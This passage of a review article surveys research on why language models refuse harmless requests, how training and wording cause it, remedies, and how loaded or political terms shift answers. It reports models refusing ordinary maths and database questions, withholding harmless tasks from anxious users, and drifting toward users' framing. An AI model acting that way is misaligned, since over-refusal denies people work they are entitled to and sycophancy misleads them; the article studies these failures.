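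To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to remove the harm and keep the rest. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving the documents legally. They then trained an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which rarely refuses. Before training, it refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up requests. After training on harmful requests alone, it refused all of them. When the training also included ordinary harmless requests, with four times the weight of the harmful ones, it still refused 71%.

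The 100% figure is weak evidence, because a model that has seen only refusals may refuse anything. The researchers also reworded the cleaned-up requests in three steps, each further from the original. By the last step, the request no longer mentioned the filing cabinet and asked about safely obtaining documents from an office. The model trained only on refusals still refused 96% of these distant versions, but the one with mixed training refused 45%, down from 71%. That drop suggests that a model is more likely to refuse a new request the more closely it resembles the harmful ones.

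Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, express this spread as a formula. If a training step teaches the model to refuse request x, the effect on another request, x′, is roughly:

change in P(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K measures how much the adjustments to a model that change its answer to one request also change its answer to another. Lu and colleagues found that K between harmful requests and harmless look-alikes was high and stayed high throughout safety training. Teaching a model to refuse a question about killing a person therefore also pushes it toward refusing one about killing a Python process, and ordinary training doesn't separate the two. In all three models they trained, refusals of both kinds of request rose together.

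Training may also stop before the model has learned to recognize intent. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, tracked a model during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Over about the first 40 steps, the model came to rely on the formatting markers that surround a chat prompt. By step 100 it relied on them less but refused even more harmless requests, which Liu and colleagues attribute to sensitive words such as "exploit". This is an inference, because they tracked refusals over time and did not measure the influence of particular words. By step 100 the model was also earning almost the full reward, so it had little to gain from learning about intent.

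### Neutral phrases can be triggers too

If any recurring feature can become a cue, loaded words are only part of the cause of over-refusal. Nobody in these experiments tested "can you help me" on its own, but alarming vocabulary doesn't easily explain several of the results. While Lu and colleagues were training a small Qwen model, the probability it assigned to a refusal reached about 10% even for ordinary prompts. One prompt they tracked was a question about what happens when a hurricane forms.

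López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom? Boundary-Aware Self-Distillation for Controlled LLM Safety Refusal*, trained Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests about only one subject, political persuasion. The model then refused 74% of XSTest's safe questions, up from 2%. Few of those questions concern politics, so political vocabulary cannot explain most of the increase. The training may have made the model more likely to refuse in general, with alarming but harmless questions among the first affected.

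After safety training that included about 22,000 ordinary harmless examples, the uncensored Llama 3 refused 96% of grade-school maths problems and 99% of database queries. Xue and colleagues suggest that database words such as "drop", "inject" and "execute" act as triggers. That could explain some of the refused queries, but maths problems rarely contain such words. The model seems to have learned to refuse almost anything unlike its harmless examples.

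### The effect of stock refusals

The sample responses matter as well as the requests. Most responses open with a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then explain what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim (2026) separated the two parts in *Refuse without Refusal*. They took four base models, which had received no instruction or safety training, and trained each on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests. The sample responses to the harmful requests contained the stock refusal, the explanation, or both.

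Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of XSTest's safe questions after training on sample responses that contained both a stock refusal sentence and an explanation. It answered 60% when the stock sentence was moved to the end of the responses, and 71% after training on explanations alone.

Kim and Kim then tied the stock refusal to single words: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". They trained five versions of the Llama model, one per word, on the same 256 harmful requests. In each version's training data, the responses to the about 51 requests containing that word opened with a stock refusal, while the rest gave only an explanation. The table shows what share of 50 harmless prompts containing each word the models answered.

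| Word in the harmless prompt | No stock refusals in training | Stock refusal attached to another word (average of four versions) | Stock refusal attached to this word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80% | 83% | 70% |
| Kill | 82% | 82.5% | 76% |
| Money | 60% | 42% | 36% |
| Steal | 64% | 65.5% | 52% |
| Shoot | 88% | 88.5% | 72% |

Each version answered fewer harmless prompts containing its own word than the other versions did. The drop for "money" was the largest, at 24 points, but 18 of those points appeared whichever word had the stock refusal, and Kim and Kim do not explain why. The remaining 6 points, or three prompts out of 50, are specific to "money". The effect for "kill" is about as small, and either could be chance. The drops for "drug", "steal" and "shoot" are between 13 and 17 points.

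This is the most direct evidence that training can tie refusal to a particular word. The requests and explanations were the same in all five versions, and only the stock sentences moved. A question about shooting a goal shares little with a harmful request except the word "shoot", yet a few dozen formulaic apologies were apparently enough to make the model more likely to refuse such questions.

The stock sentence does not even need to express a refusal. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of the explanations instead, the share of XSTest's safe questions that the model answered fell from 71% to 44%, nearly as low as with a real refusal. Using 15 differently worded refusals brought the share back up only to 55%. A likely explanation is that the model can easily learn to produce a fixed opening in response to a crude cue, and the rest of the response then follows the pattern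 from training.

Kim and Kim also blanked out each part of a prompt in turn to see which most affected the model's certainty about the first word of its answer. They classified the results for 79 XSTest questions by hand. In the model trained with stock refusals, the most influential part was a risky word in 61% of the questions and a meaningless fragment in 30%. In the model trained on explanations alone, the most influential part was a meaningful part of the question in all but one case.

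Explanations kept most of their advantage over stock refusals even when cut to one sentence, about the length of a stock refusal, so their greater length doesn't account for most of the difference. The pattern also held in models of up to 72 billion parameters and with eight times as many harmful examples. But the best of these models refused far more harmless questions than commercial models do, so the experiment is better evidence about how training ties refusal to words than about how often this affects users.

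### Changing the training examples

The most obvious remedy is to show the model the same cues in harmless requests, so that they no longer predict refusal. Xue and colleagues used 248 cleaned-up requests with helpful answers in place of the 22,000 ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues masked each word of a harmful request in turn, measured how much the likelihood of the refusal changed, and had GPT-4o write harmless requests around the most influential words. López-Ávila and colleagues generated pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same subject.

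Lu and colleagues tried to reduce the similarity before ordinary safety training, using a method they call contrastive refinement. They trained the model to move its hidden states for harmful requests away from those for harmless look-alikes at a middle layer, and kept the later layers fixed.

The table gives one result for each remedy, showing what improved and what got worse. Each cell compares the model without the remedy to the model with it. "Harmful requests answered" means the model did not refuse, or an automated judge rated its answer unsafe.

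| Change to training | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Matched harmless examples (Xue and colleagues) | 99.9% to 59.2% | 1.4% to 8.0% |
| The same examples with reinforcement learning (Xue and colleagues) | 98.5% to 57.1% | 8.2% to 25.3% |
| Harmless requests built around sensitive words (Liu and colleagues) | 74.3% to 28.7% | 0.1% to 1.6% |
| Harmful and harmless pairs (López-Ávila and colleagues) | 32.9% to 4.2% | 8.1% to 12.3% |
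| Contrastive refinement (Lu and colleagues) | 66% to 29% | 5% to 6% |
| Explanations without stock refusals (Kim and Kim) | 61% to 29% | 2% to 6% |

The rows cannot be ranked because the models, tests and judges all differ. Safety fell in every row, but some of the lost safety was of doubtful value. With ordinary harmless examples, Xue and colleagues' model refused 98.6% of harmful requests and 99.9% of harmless ones from OR-Bench's hard subset, so it was refusing nearly everything, whether harmful or not. With matched examples, it refused 92% of the harmful requests and 59% of the harmless ones.

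Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on who is asking. Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 askers are malicious, and that these tests represent the two groups fairly. Matched examples would change the outcomes as follows:

additional honest askers helped = 9,900 × (0.9985 − 0.5921) ≈ 4,020

additional malicious askers helped = 100 × (0.0795 − 0.0136) ≈ 7

The change would be worth making unless helping one malicious asker did about 600 times as much damage as refusing an honest one, which it might for some requests, such as those about biological weapons.

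The match between harmless and harmful examples mattered more than the number of examples. When Xue and colleagues used harmless examples that were less similar to the harmful requests, refusals on a general set of user questions rose from 21% to at least 55%, while the share of harmful requests answered fell from 8% to about 4%. Matching still does not fully solve the problem, since the same model refused only 17% of OR-Bench's hard prompts before any of this training.

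Liu and colleagues also built harmless requests around words chosen at random from harmful ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, training on these requests reduced false refusals about two-thirds as much as using the most sensitive words, but it weakened defence against harmful requests more. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from seeing any harmless request that resembles a harmful one, so finding the exact words that trigger refusal may matter less. Their full method, which adds a component to reduce reliance on formatting, performed similarly to the word-based part alone, with 31.0% of harmless requests refused and 2.9% of harmful ones answered.

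Training on the pairs gave the best results on harmless requests, but the test was easier. It used new pairs made the same way as the training pairs, all about political persuasion, so the result is weak evidence about other subjects.

Contrastive refinement reduced refusals more than ordinary training on the same examples. When Lu and colleagues added the harmless look-alikes from XSTest to the safety training data, Qwen2.5-7B's refusals on OR-Bench fell from 66% to 47%. Using the same prompts for contrastive refinement lowered them to 29%. But the method had drawbacks besides its effect on safety. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 45% to 39%, and an automated judge preferred its answers to those of the ordinarily trained model only 46% of the time.

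*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* and the other studies described above change the model's training. Other remedies intervene while the model is answering, for example by removing a refusal direction, and *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) treats these as a separate group. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, one such method reduced Qwen2.5-7B's refusals on OR-Bench to the same 29%, but the judge preferred its answers only 36% of the time, compared with 46% for contrastive refinement.

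Dropping the stock refusals may be the easiest change, since it requires only editing existing examples. On four tests that included disguised harmful requests, Kim and Kim's Llama model did about as well when trained on explanations alone as on explanations with stock refusals. Explanations also worked better when they named the problem. After training on explanations like "Counterfeiting money is illegal", the model answered 80% of XSTest's safe questions, compared with 66% after explanations that mentioned only "this kind of behavior". This fits the idea that the trouble starts with refusals that don't indicate which part of a request is harmful.

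Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, rely even less on refusals in training. Most of their training examples are answers to personality and values questionnaires, written in the voice of an honest, kind fictional character. They added only a few harmful requests with refusals, and they report fewer false refusals than with standard training.

### Answering part of the request

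The remedies described so far still have the model either answer or refuse. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider move in safety training from bare refusals toward explanations and safer alternatives. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with its own version, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), which judges the safety of the model's answer instead of the user's apparent intent.

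Their example shows what can go wrong when a model decides whether to refuse by judging the user's intent. OpenAI's earlier model o3 received two requests for the same electrical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. One read like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered it in full. The other began by asking how to light the material at a distance, and o3 refused, although a full answer would have been equally dangerous in both cases. The requests differed in several words, so the example doesn't show that any single word caused the refusal.

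In safe-completion training, the model earns a reward for each answer:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose a full answer to a dangerous question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general answer without the dangerous details scores 0.6 and 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general answer. A loaded word in the request no longer determines the response by making the user look malicious. It could still influence the scores, because the models that assign them also read the request.

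Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two otherwise identical models, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model gave safer answers when the user's intent was unclear. The two models were about equally safe on plainly harmless and plainly malicious requests overall, though the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity. Human reviewers, who saw 2,000 prompts, rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

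Honest users can also lose useful detail. When GPT-5 received the engineering version of the fireworks question, it withheld the numbers and offered safety standards and a checklist for suppliers. A professional who needed the figures would have done better with o3. OpenAI's policy still calls for a refusal when a user states an intention to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed, and this is a fair use of wording as evidence. The study did not vary single words, so it cannot show how much less GPT-5 reacts to a loaded word that says nothing about intent.

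## Do loaded words change what a model thinks the user wants?

A loaded word can spoil an answer without causing a refusal if it leads the model to misjudge what the user is asking for or why. The small model that took a stray "pornographic" for an instruction about its answer made this kind of mistake. There is less evidence on this than on refusals, because few studies measure the intent a model attributes to the user while changing only one word. Most change a whole sentence, which gives the model more to react to.

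### A recipe in the enemy's language

Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026), in *We're Cooked!*, changed a single word in a translation request. They gave eight models a recipe in English and asked for a translation into the language of the "enemy", "aggressor", "coloniser" or "neighbour", without naming a language or country. A human translator would probably ask which language the user meant. The requests were written in English and 16 other languages. The recipe was for either a national dish, such as Ukrainian borscht, or plain pancakes.

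The models often guessed the output language. All eight produced Russian translations for requests in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian and Azerbaijani, Arabic for requests in Hebrew, Spanish for Portuguese and Lao for Thai. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked for clarification most often, and few models refused outright. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only 11 different pairings of request and output language, GPT-5 produced 25, and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and the four Chinese models each produced between 35 and 42.

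Reasons for the choice appeared most often in responses from Kimi K3, Mistral Large, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5, which usually cited a war, an occupation or colonial rule. Responses from Qwen 3.7 Plus seldom included a reason, so its users could receive a recipe in Russian without learning that the model had made an assumption about who their enemy was.

The effect of the hostile words is harder to determine. Russian was the most common result other than English for nearly every combination of model and word, apparently including most of those with "neighbour". Four of the 16 languages come from former Soviet republics other than Russia, so the choice of languages may explain much of Russian's frequency.

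The four words also refer to different things. A country's enemy and its neighbour may be different countries, so a model that changes the language when the word changes may be interpreting the request correctly. When a Ukrainian user asks for the aggressor's language, Russian is a sensible guess. Testing the effect of loaded wording would require two words for the same country, such as "enemy" and "opponent".

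For a speaker of Irish or Hindi, the obvious coloniser's language is English, and the recipe was already in English. A model that returned the recipe unchanged might have answered correctly or might have done nothing.

Gorovaia and colleagues describe patterns but do not test them statistically. Their 15,680 answers include ten repeats of every prompt at a setting where a model nearly always picks its most likely next word, so many of the repeats are probably near-copies. Without the repeats, there are 1,568 combinations of prompt and model. Each model usually gets two prompts per word in each language other than English, one for the national dish and one for pancakes. They conclude that every model is sensitive to the word, which is plausible, but the design cannot show how much of the variation is due to chance. They also warn that translating into a language does not mean a model has taken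 a political side.

### An anxious sentence before a harmless request

An emotion word describes the user's state and usually shouldn't change how a model interprets the request. Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EmoRSS*. They put a sentence about the user's feelings before each of 512 requests, half of them harmless. Every request had a calm version, such as "My stomach feels at ease while I describe this", and an anxious one, such as "My stomach feels knotted with anxiety while I describe this".

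The 48 sentence pairs came in six styles, from open statements of fear to short, agitated remarks. A human rater and GPT-4o scored the anxious versions 2.7 points higher for distress on a five-point scale. They also checked 64 complete pairs and found that the added sentence never changed what the user was asking for. The researchers built their remedy on half of the requests and tested it on the other half, which included 128 harmless requests.

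The table shows how often two models refused the harmless requests. The last three rows show the effect of changing the models' hidden states.

| Version of the request | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Calm sentence | 17.2% | 6.3% |
| Anxious sentence | 21.4% | 22.9% |
| Anxious sentence, emotional shift subtracted | 18.8% | 18.0% |
| Anxious sentence, random change of the same size | 19.5% | 21.1% |
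| Anxious sentence, amplified subtraction | 7.3% | 7.3% |

Llama's increase amounts to only about five requests, so the result depends mainly on Qwen, whose counts are not quite consistent. A refusal rate of 22.9% should mean more than 25 refusals among Qwen's answers to 128 anxious requests. But when the researchers sorted those answers by how much they helped, only 18 counted as refusals or deflections.

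The calm sentence is the neutral control, as "garden" was for stray words, but it is slightly odd because few people announce that their stomach feels at ease. If it lowers refusals, the anxious sentence accounts for only part of the gap. Testing a third version with no added sentence would show how much each sentence changes the refusal rate.

The refusals suggest that Llama and Qwen treated the user's distress as the real subject of the anxious messages. After a calm opening, Llama explained how to write a story that resembles a deception, but after an anxious one, it refused and advised the user to contact a mental health professional. Qwen wrote the calm user a story about a character who uses heroin, but told the anxious user that such a story could be harmful and recommended a support group.

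Some caution is reasonable when a person in distress asks about heroin, since they may be at more risk than a calm person. Anxiety has no obvious connection to plotting a deception. Even where the concern is fair, it is a reason to add a kind word or a helpline to the story, but the models withheld the story.

A model can also fail without refusing, by comforting the user and never getting to the task. Miao and colleagues therefore counted the answers that dealt with the request as well as the refusals. Llama dealt with 98 of the 128 anxious requests and Qwen with 110.

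Emotional wording does not always make models more cautious. In the experiment with conflicting instructions, models were more likely to follow an instruction when an emotional appeal came before it. Miao and colleagues also cite research in which stressful text made models more willing to help with harmful requests. In their own test, models' willingness to help with such requests did not shift consistently in either direction.

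### Subtracting the emotion

The remedy works on hidden states. Miao and colleagues first found the layer where a simple classifier best separated refused requests from answered ones. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state into thousands of features of which only a few are active at once, and picked the 32 features most closely aligned with refusal. The average change in those features from the calm version to the anxious one gives a vector v, which they subtract just before the model starts its answer:

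new state = old state − ρ × v

Setting ρ = 1 removes the estimated emotional shift once. This lowered refusals by 2.6 points on Llama, but a random change of the same size lowered them by 1.8, a difference of about one request out of 128. On Qwen, the drops were 4.9 and 1.8 points, a difference of about four requests. In another test, a random push applied throughout the answer cut Llama's refusals by 5.7 points, more than the anxious sentence had added. Because random changes can affect refusals this much, these results are weak evidence for any particular direction.

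Refusals fell further, to 7.3% on both models, at much larger doses (ρ = 20 for Llama and ρ = 10 for Qwen). For Llama that is less than half the rate for calm users, so at this dose the method is suppressing refusals in general instead of undoing the effect of emotion. Miao and colleagues warn against interpreting these doses as exact cancellation.

The larger doses also had drawbacks. Qwen answered 2.1% of harmful requests, up from 0.5%, and its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 65.0% to 61.5%. Llama did not get worse on either measure. Both models became more useful but less warm. Qwen had acknowledged the user's feelings and still done the task in 61 answers, and 18 of those now skipped the acknowledgement.

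### Tone without a change of purpose

An emotional sentence can change a model's answer even when the user's request is clear. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) used 570 multiple-choice questions, where the user clearly wants the correct letter. They asked each question either on its own or after a remark in one of six tones, from flattering to threatening. One of the very rude remarks was "Hey gofer, figure this out." The table shows the average percentage of correct answers over ten runs for the questions without a remark and for four of the tones.

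| Model | No remark | Polite | Very rude | Threatening | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 81.0 | 81.2 | 79.3 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5 nano | 82.4 | 81.1 | 78.0 | 71.2 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 90.7 | 89.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9 | 73.0 | 67.0 | 64.2 | 60.5 |

No tone was best for every model. Threats lowered GPT-5 nano's score by 11 points but slightly raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's, while flattery did the most harm to Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In an earlier test of GPT-4o on 50 questions, Dobariya and Kumar had found that very rude prompts beat very polite ones by 84.8% to 80.8%. In the new study's ten runs on the same questions, that advantage nearly disappeared, with scores of 82.6% and 82.2%.

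The bare questions had no added text, so the study cannot separate the effect of an insult from that of any opening remark, and even meaningless filler can have a large effect. Still, the drops call for caution in interpreting the emotion experiments, because an anxious sentence might make a model answer worse simply by disrupting its processing, without changing the intent it attributes to the user.

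Bardol (2025), in *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly — Until It Doesn't*, reports a better-known effect of tone, an "emotional rebound" in which GPT-4 gives comforting answers to negative questions. Bardol put 52 questions to GPT-4 in neutral, positive and negative versions. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4 answered each version only once and rated its own answers as positive, neutral or negative.

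The neutral, positive and negative versions of the questions differ more in opinion than in emotion. One neutral version was "Does coffee improve concentration?" The positive version described this benefit as obvious, and the negative one described it as "dubious". GPT-4 gave positive answers to 15% of the neutral versions and 50% of the positive ones, a shift that resembles sycophancy.

The evidence for the rebound is that 35% of answers to the negative versions were positive. But those questions ended with "Don't you think so?", and GPT-4 had to rate whether its answer was affirmative. Some of the positive answers may therefore have agreed with the user's doubt, which would be the opposite of a rebound. Bardol also reports that tone stopped mattering on sensitive topics such as justice and drugs. Yet in the paper's breakdown for those topics, 67% of answers to the negative versions were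 negative, compared with none of the answers to the positive versions.

### Explaining what somebody else meant

Users often ask a model to interpret the behaviour of someone who is not in the conversation. The user's choice of words matters to whether the model reads that person charitably, because those words are most of the information it has. A user who writes that her supervisor has been "cold" has already interpreted the behaviour, whereas "quiet" would have left more interpretations open.

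In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 24 questions of this kind to versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini from March 2025. The questions covered romance, friendship, teachers and workplaces, and none contained enough information to settle what the other person meant. Only 9 of the 72 answers did not settle on one interpretation. The other 63 gave advice that assumed one, often after a hedge such as "maybe" or "it seems".

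The researchers wrote half of the questions in the first person and half in the third. The models developed the suggested interpretation into a fuller story in 36% of first-person answers and 19% of third-person ones. They replaced it with a different but equally confident story in 8% of first-person answers and 17% of third-person ones. In questions about teachers and students, they went along with the suggested interpretation in 4 of 9 first-person answers and in none of the 9 third-person ones.

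That looks like a shift toward the user's side, but the two sets of questions differed in more than grammatical person. A first-person question about a supervisor ended with "Am I overthinking this?", which gives the model a worry to confirm or dismiss, while a third-person question about a teacher asked what might be going on. One researcher did all the coding, and the standard was strict, since any recommendation that presupposed an interpretation counted against the model. Yuan and colleagues did not test single words, but swapping "cold" for "quiet" in their questions would be an easy next step.

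In *Reading Too Much Into It?*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) varied what users disclosed about themselves. They wrote 604 short accounts of ambiguous social episodes and asked eight models for possible explanations. Some versions added a statement describing symptoms of depression or social anxiety without changing the episode.

Negative explanations made up 30.5% of the total without a disclosure, 33.6% with a disclosure of social anxiety and 38.9% with a disclosure of depression. The change varied a lot between models. With depression, the share rose from 22.7% to 39.2% for Qwen3-8B, but only from 34.6% to 38.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The share of explanations that portrayed the user favorably also rose slightly, from 18.2% to 20.7% with depression and 21.3% with social anxiety.

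The models therefore interpreted the situation more negatively and were gentler in judging the person asking. Part of this could be fair, because if a user has been withdrawn for weeks, that may well have something to do with a friend's silence. But people with depression already tend to favour negative explanations of ambiguous events, as Fong and colleagues note, so a model that also favours them may strengthen the habit. The study had no control in which users disclosed something neutral about themselves, so some of the shift may come from adding personal details of any kind.

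Asking again also changed the answers. The researchers scored each explanation by how it portrayed the user and how firmly the model endorsed it:

score = average of (direction × certainty)

Direction is +1 for an explanation favourable to the user, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for an unfavourable one. Certainty is 1/3 for a possibility, 2/3 for a preferred explanation and 1 for a confident one. Over four rounds of questions that added no new facts, the average rose from 0.04 to 0.18 when the user disclosed nothing and from 0.05 to 0.23 when the user disclosed social anxiety. The last question asked for a clearer answer, which accounts for some of the added certainty. But models were less certain when asked that question at the start than when asked it after the earlier rounds.

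### When the user states a motive

Stating a motive is the most direct way to tell a model what a user wants. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave nine models the same queries with no motive, a benign one or a malicious one. For example, one query asked for classic jokes, either to collect in a coffee-table book or to use against particular groups. The study kept the 45 queries for which at least five of six human annotators agreed on what each motive implied.

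With these harmless-looking queries, the models often complied when the motive was benign and held back in various ways when it was malicious. With 440 queries that sounded harmful from the start, they refused more often overall, and the motive still affected how they refused. Models can therefore use stated intent. They should do so, because a user who announces a plan to offend people leaves little doubt about what they want.

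Each motive was stated in a full sentence that left little to infer, so this does not show that models correctly infer intent from a single word. A stated malicious motive is also stronger evidence than a benign one, because an attacker has good reason to invent a benign motive, while an honest user has no reason to invent a malicious one.

Zheng and colleagues also examined six models that score answers, including reward models of the kind developers use in training. When the harmless-looking queries came with a malicious motive, most of these models switched from preferring full or partial help to preferring a flat or explained refusal. On the harmful-sounding queries, two of the reward models ranked full help highest whatever the motive. A model trained on such scores could learn to weigh intent heavily or hardly at all, depending on which scoring model the developer chose.

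A simple experiment would answer this question. A researcher would write two requests that leave the motive unstated and differ only in whether they say "script" or "payload", then ask the model in a separate conversation who is likely to be making each request and why. Safety classifiers that write down a user's goal could also provide the measurement. Comparing their descriptions of the two requests would show whether the word changed the intent attributed to the user or only the response.

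### Refusals that imply bad intent or illness

No one has run that test yet, but the wording of refusals offers indirect evidence. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* classifies the answers of 16 models to 200 harmful prompts. It found that 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason, such as harm or illegality, and 23% gave no reason. Only 6% cited the model's own rules, which puts the responsibility on the developer. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals.

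A model can give an ethical reason, such as calling an act harmful, without claiming that the user means to commit it. The taxonomy's disapproval category includes reasons that accuse the user and reasons that don't, so the counts don't show how often models attributed bad intent.

Some refusals imply that the user has violent urges or a disorder. Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused to explain how to paralyse someone with a knife, then urged the user to see a professional if they were having thoughts of harming others. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to help find child abuse material and gave the number of a helpline for people attracted to children. The coding scheme counts these remarks as empathy because they express concern for the user.

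These requests were harmful, and the guess will be right for some of the people who send them. A helpline is easy to mention and might prevent abuse. But the same offer can insult a crime writer who wants a convincing stabbing, and the model can't tell from the prompt alone which of them is asking. The anxious users in the emotion experiment received similar advice after harmless requests, with even less reason. In both cases the model inferred something about the user's mental health from the wording of the request.

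About 40% of refusals in the suicide and self-harm category, where disapproval could do the most damage, presented the request or its intent as wrong. Yet these refusals were also the most sympathetic of any category. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those released in early 2026 apologised in at most 4%.

### What developers ask for

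*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models. It asks Claude to find "the most plausible interpretation" of what people want, and to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". It also rejects the idea that an unhelpful answer is automatically safe.

Askell and colleagues' advice on distress fits the emotion experiment closely. If a user says that a boss will fire them unless the code works, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it, but the user still wants working code. Askell and colleagues also describe a bad rule, which is to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when this does not serve the person. Llama's answer to the anxious storyteller is what that rule would produce. They worry that a model trained on such a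 rule would learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping.

The first version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, listed "Assume best intentions from the user or developer" and asking clarifying questions when necessary among its default behaviours, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec* by the blogger thezvi. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes the principle that people should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI argues against training models to choose which instructions to obey by the company's own view of what is good for society, because that would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Its models' refusals have nevertheless become more openly moral. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, whereas GPT-5.3 was more likely to express disapproval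 of the request and steer the user elsewhere.

By these standards, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled the recipe best, because they asked more often than the other models which language the user meant. The guidance may not be the cause, and Anthropic published its constitution after it released Sonnet 4.5. Asking is also an easy remedy for the recipe, since the user can answer in a few seconds. It would help less with "payload", because an attacker can answer a question about motives as easily as a student can.

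The most plausible interpretation and the most charitable one are usually the same, but for different reasons. In the earlier example of a word that malicious users favour, a model would treat the user as honest whether it looked only for the likeliest reading or assumed good intentions. The two interpretations differ when the evidence favours malice, as it does when the user in the joke query says whom the jokes are meant to hurt.

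## Do political terms pull a model's answers toward the side that uses them?

A user's choice of words can reveal her politics even when she states no opinion or motive. Someone who writes "illegal immigrants" probably favours different policies from someone who writes "undocumented migrants", and a model could adjust its answer to suit each of them. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested for this with POLI-SHIFT, a collection of political questions in matched wordings. All ten models' answers shifted toward the side whose terms the question used. The size of the shift varied widely, and its cause is unclear, since sycophancy is only one of the likely explanations.

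### From two wordings to a score

POLI-SHIFT covers ten disputes, including abortion, gun control and the war in Gaza, in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Some disputes apply in only one or two of these countries, so there are 23 combinations of dispute and country, each with five matched pairs of questions. A language model proposed the contested terms and the researchers reviewed them, so the pairs reflect the researchers' judgment of which side uses which words, not a count of actual usage.

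Seven open models and three closed ones answered every question ten times, five with a rating on a five-point scale and five with a free answer of up to 50 words. Three of the open models scored all the free answers on the same scale, and the researchers used the median score. They had registered their predictions and analysis plan before collecting data, though they added the closed models later.

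In one pair of statements about the war in Ukraine, both say that the UK should provide military assistance. One version describes the aid as going "to the Ukrainian government in response to Russia's unprovoked invasion", and the other "to the Kiev regime in response to Russia's special military operation". A model rates each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and a higher rating counts as support for Ukraine in both versions.

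Suppose a model's ratings average 4.6 with "unprovoked invasion" and 3.6 with "special military operation". Then:

effect of the terms = average with pro-side terms − average with anti-side terms = 4.6 − 3.6 = 1.0

That is close to the real average for the Ukraine questions, which was 0.89 for ratings and 0.83 for free answers.

The model's answers in this example favor the aid with either wording, but less strongly with one. A model that averaged 3.4 and 2.4 would show the same effect, but its answers would fall on opposite sides of the neutral score of 3, which the researchers count as a reversal. The reversal rate therefore depends partly on how close a model's answers already are to neutral. A model whose answers are far from neutral may seldom reverse, even if loaded terms shift its answers a lot.

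This pair swaps two terms, so it is not quite a minimal pair. "Unprovoked" also implies something about how the war began that "special military operation" does not.

### How far the answers moved

The terms shifted answers by an average of 0.74 points across all models and both formats. The table shows the effect for each model. The last column shows the difference between answers to users who said they were liberal and answers to users who said they were conservative.

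| Model | Effect of terms on ratings | Effect of terms on free answers | Effect of stated politics on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.55 | 0.92 | 1.15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.28 | 0.41 | 1.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.27 | 0.82 | 1.12 |
| Command A | 1.19 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Mistral Large | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Falcon 3 10B | 0.91 | 0.72 | no usable data |
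| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.51 | 0.27 | 1.48 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.16 | 0.25 | no usable data |

The terms reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the open models and 4.2% for the closed ones, but the closed models varied widely. In ratings, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs, about as often as a typical open model, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite switched in at most 0.9%.

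The reversal rate for free answers also depends on the judge. For the open models, it was 7.8% when Command A was the only judge and 20.5% when Llama 4 Scout was. The average shifts are more trustworthy because they changed little from judge to judge.

The terms' effect varied much more by topic than by country. It was largest on questions about Gaza (1.10 points) and gun control (1.01), and smallest on immigration (0.28).

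POLI-SHIFT also includes questions that contain loaded claims, and these moved answers further, by 1.14 points on average. But the paired questions differ in content as well as wording. One is "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?" and another is about how immigrants contribute more in taxes than they receive in benefits. A model that simply answers each question will argue for different sides.

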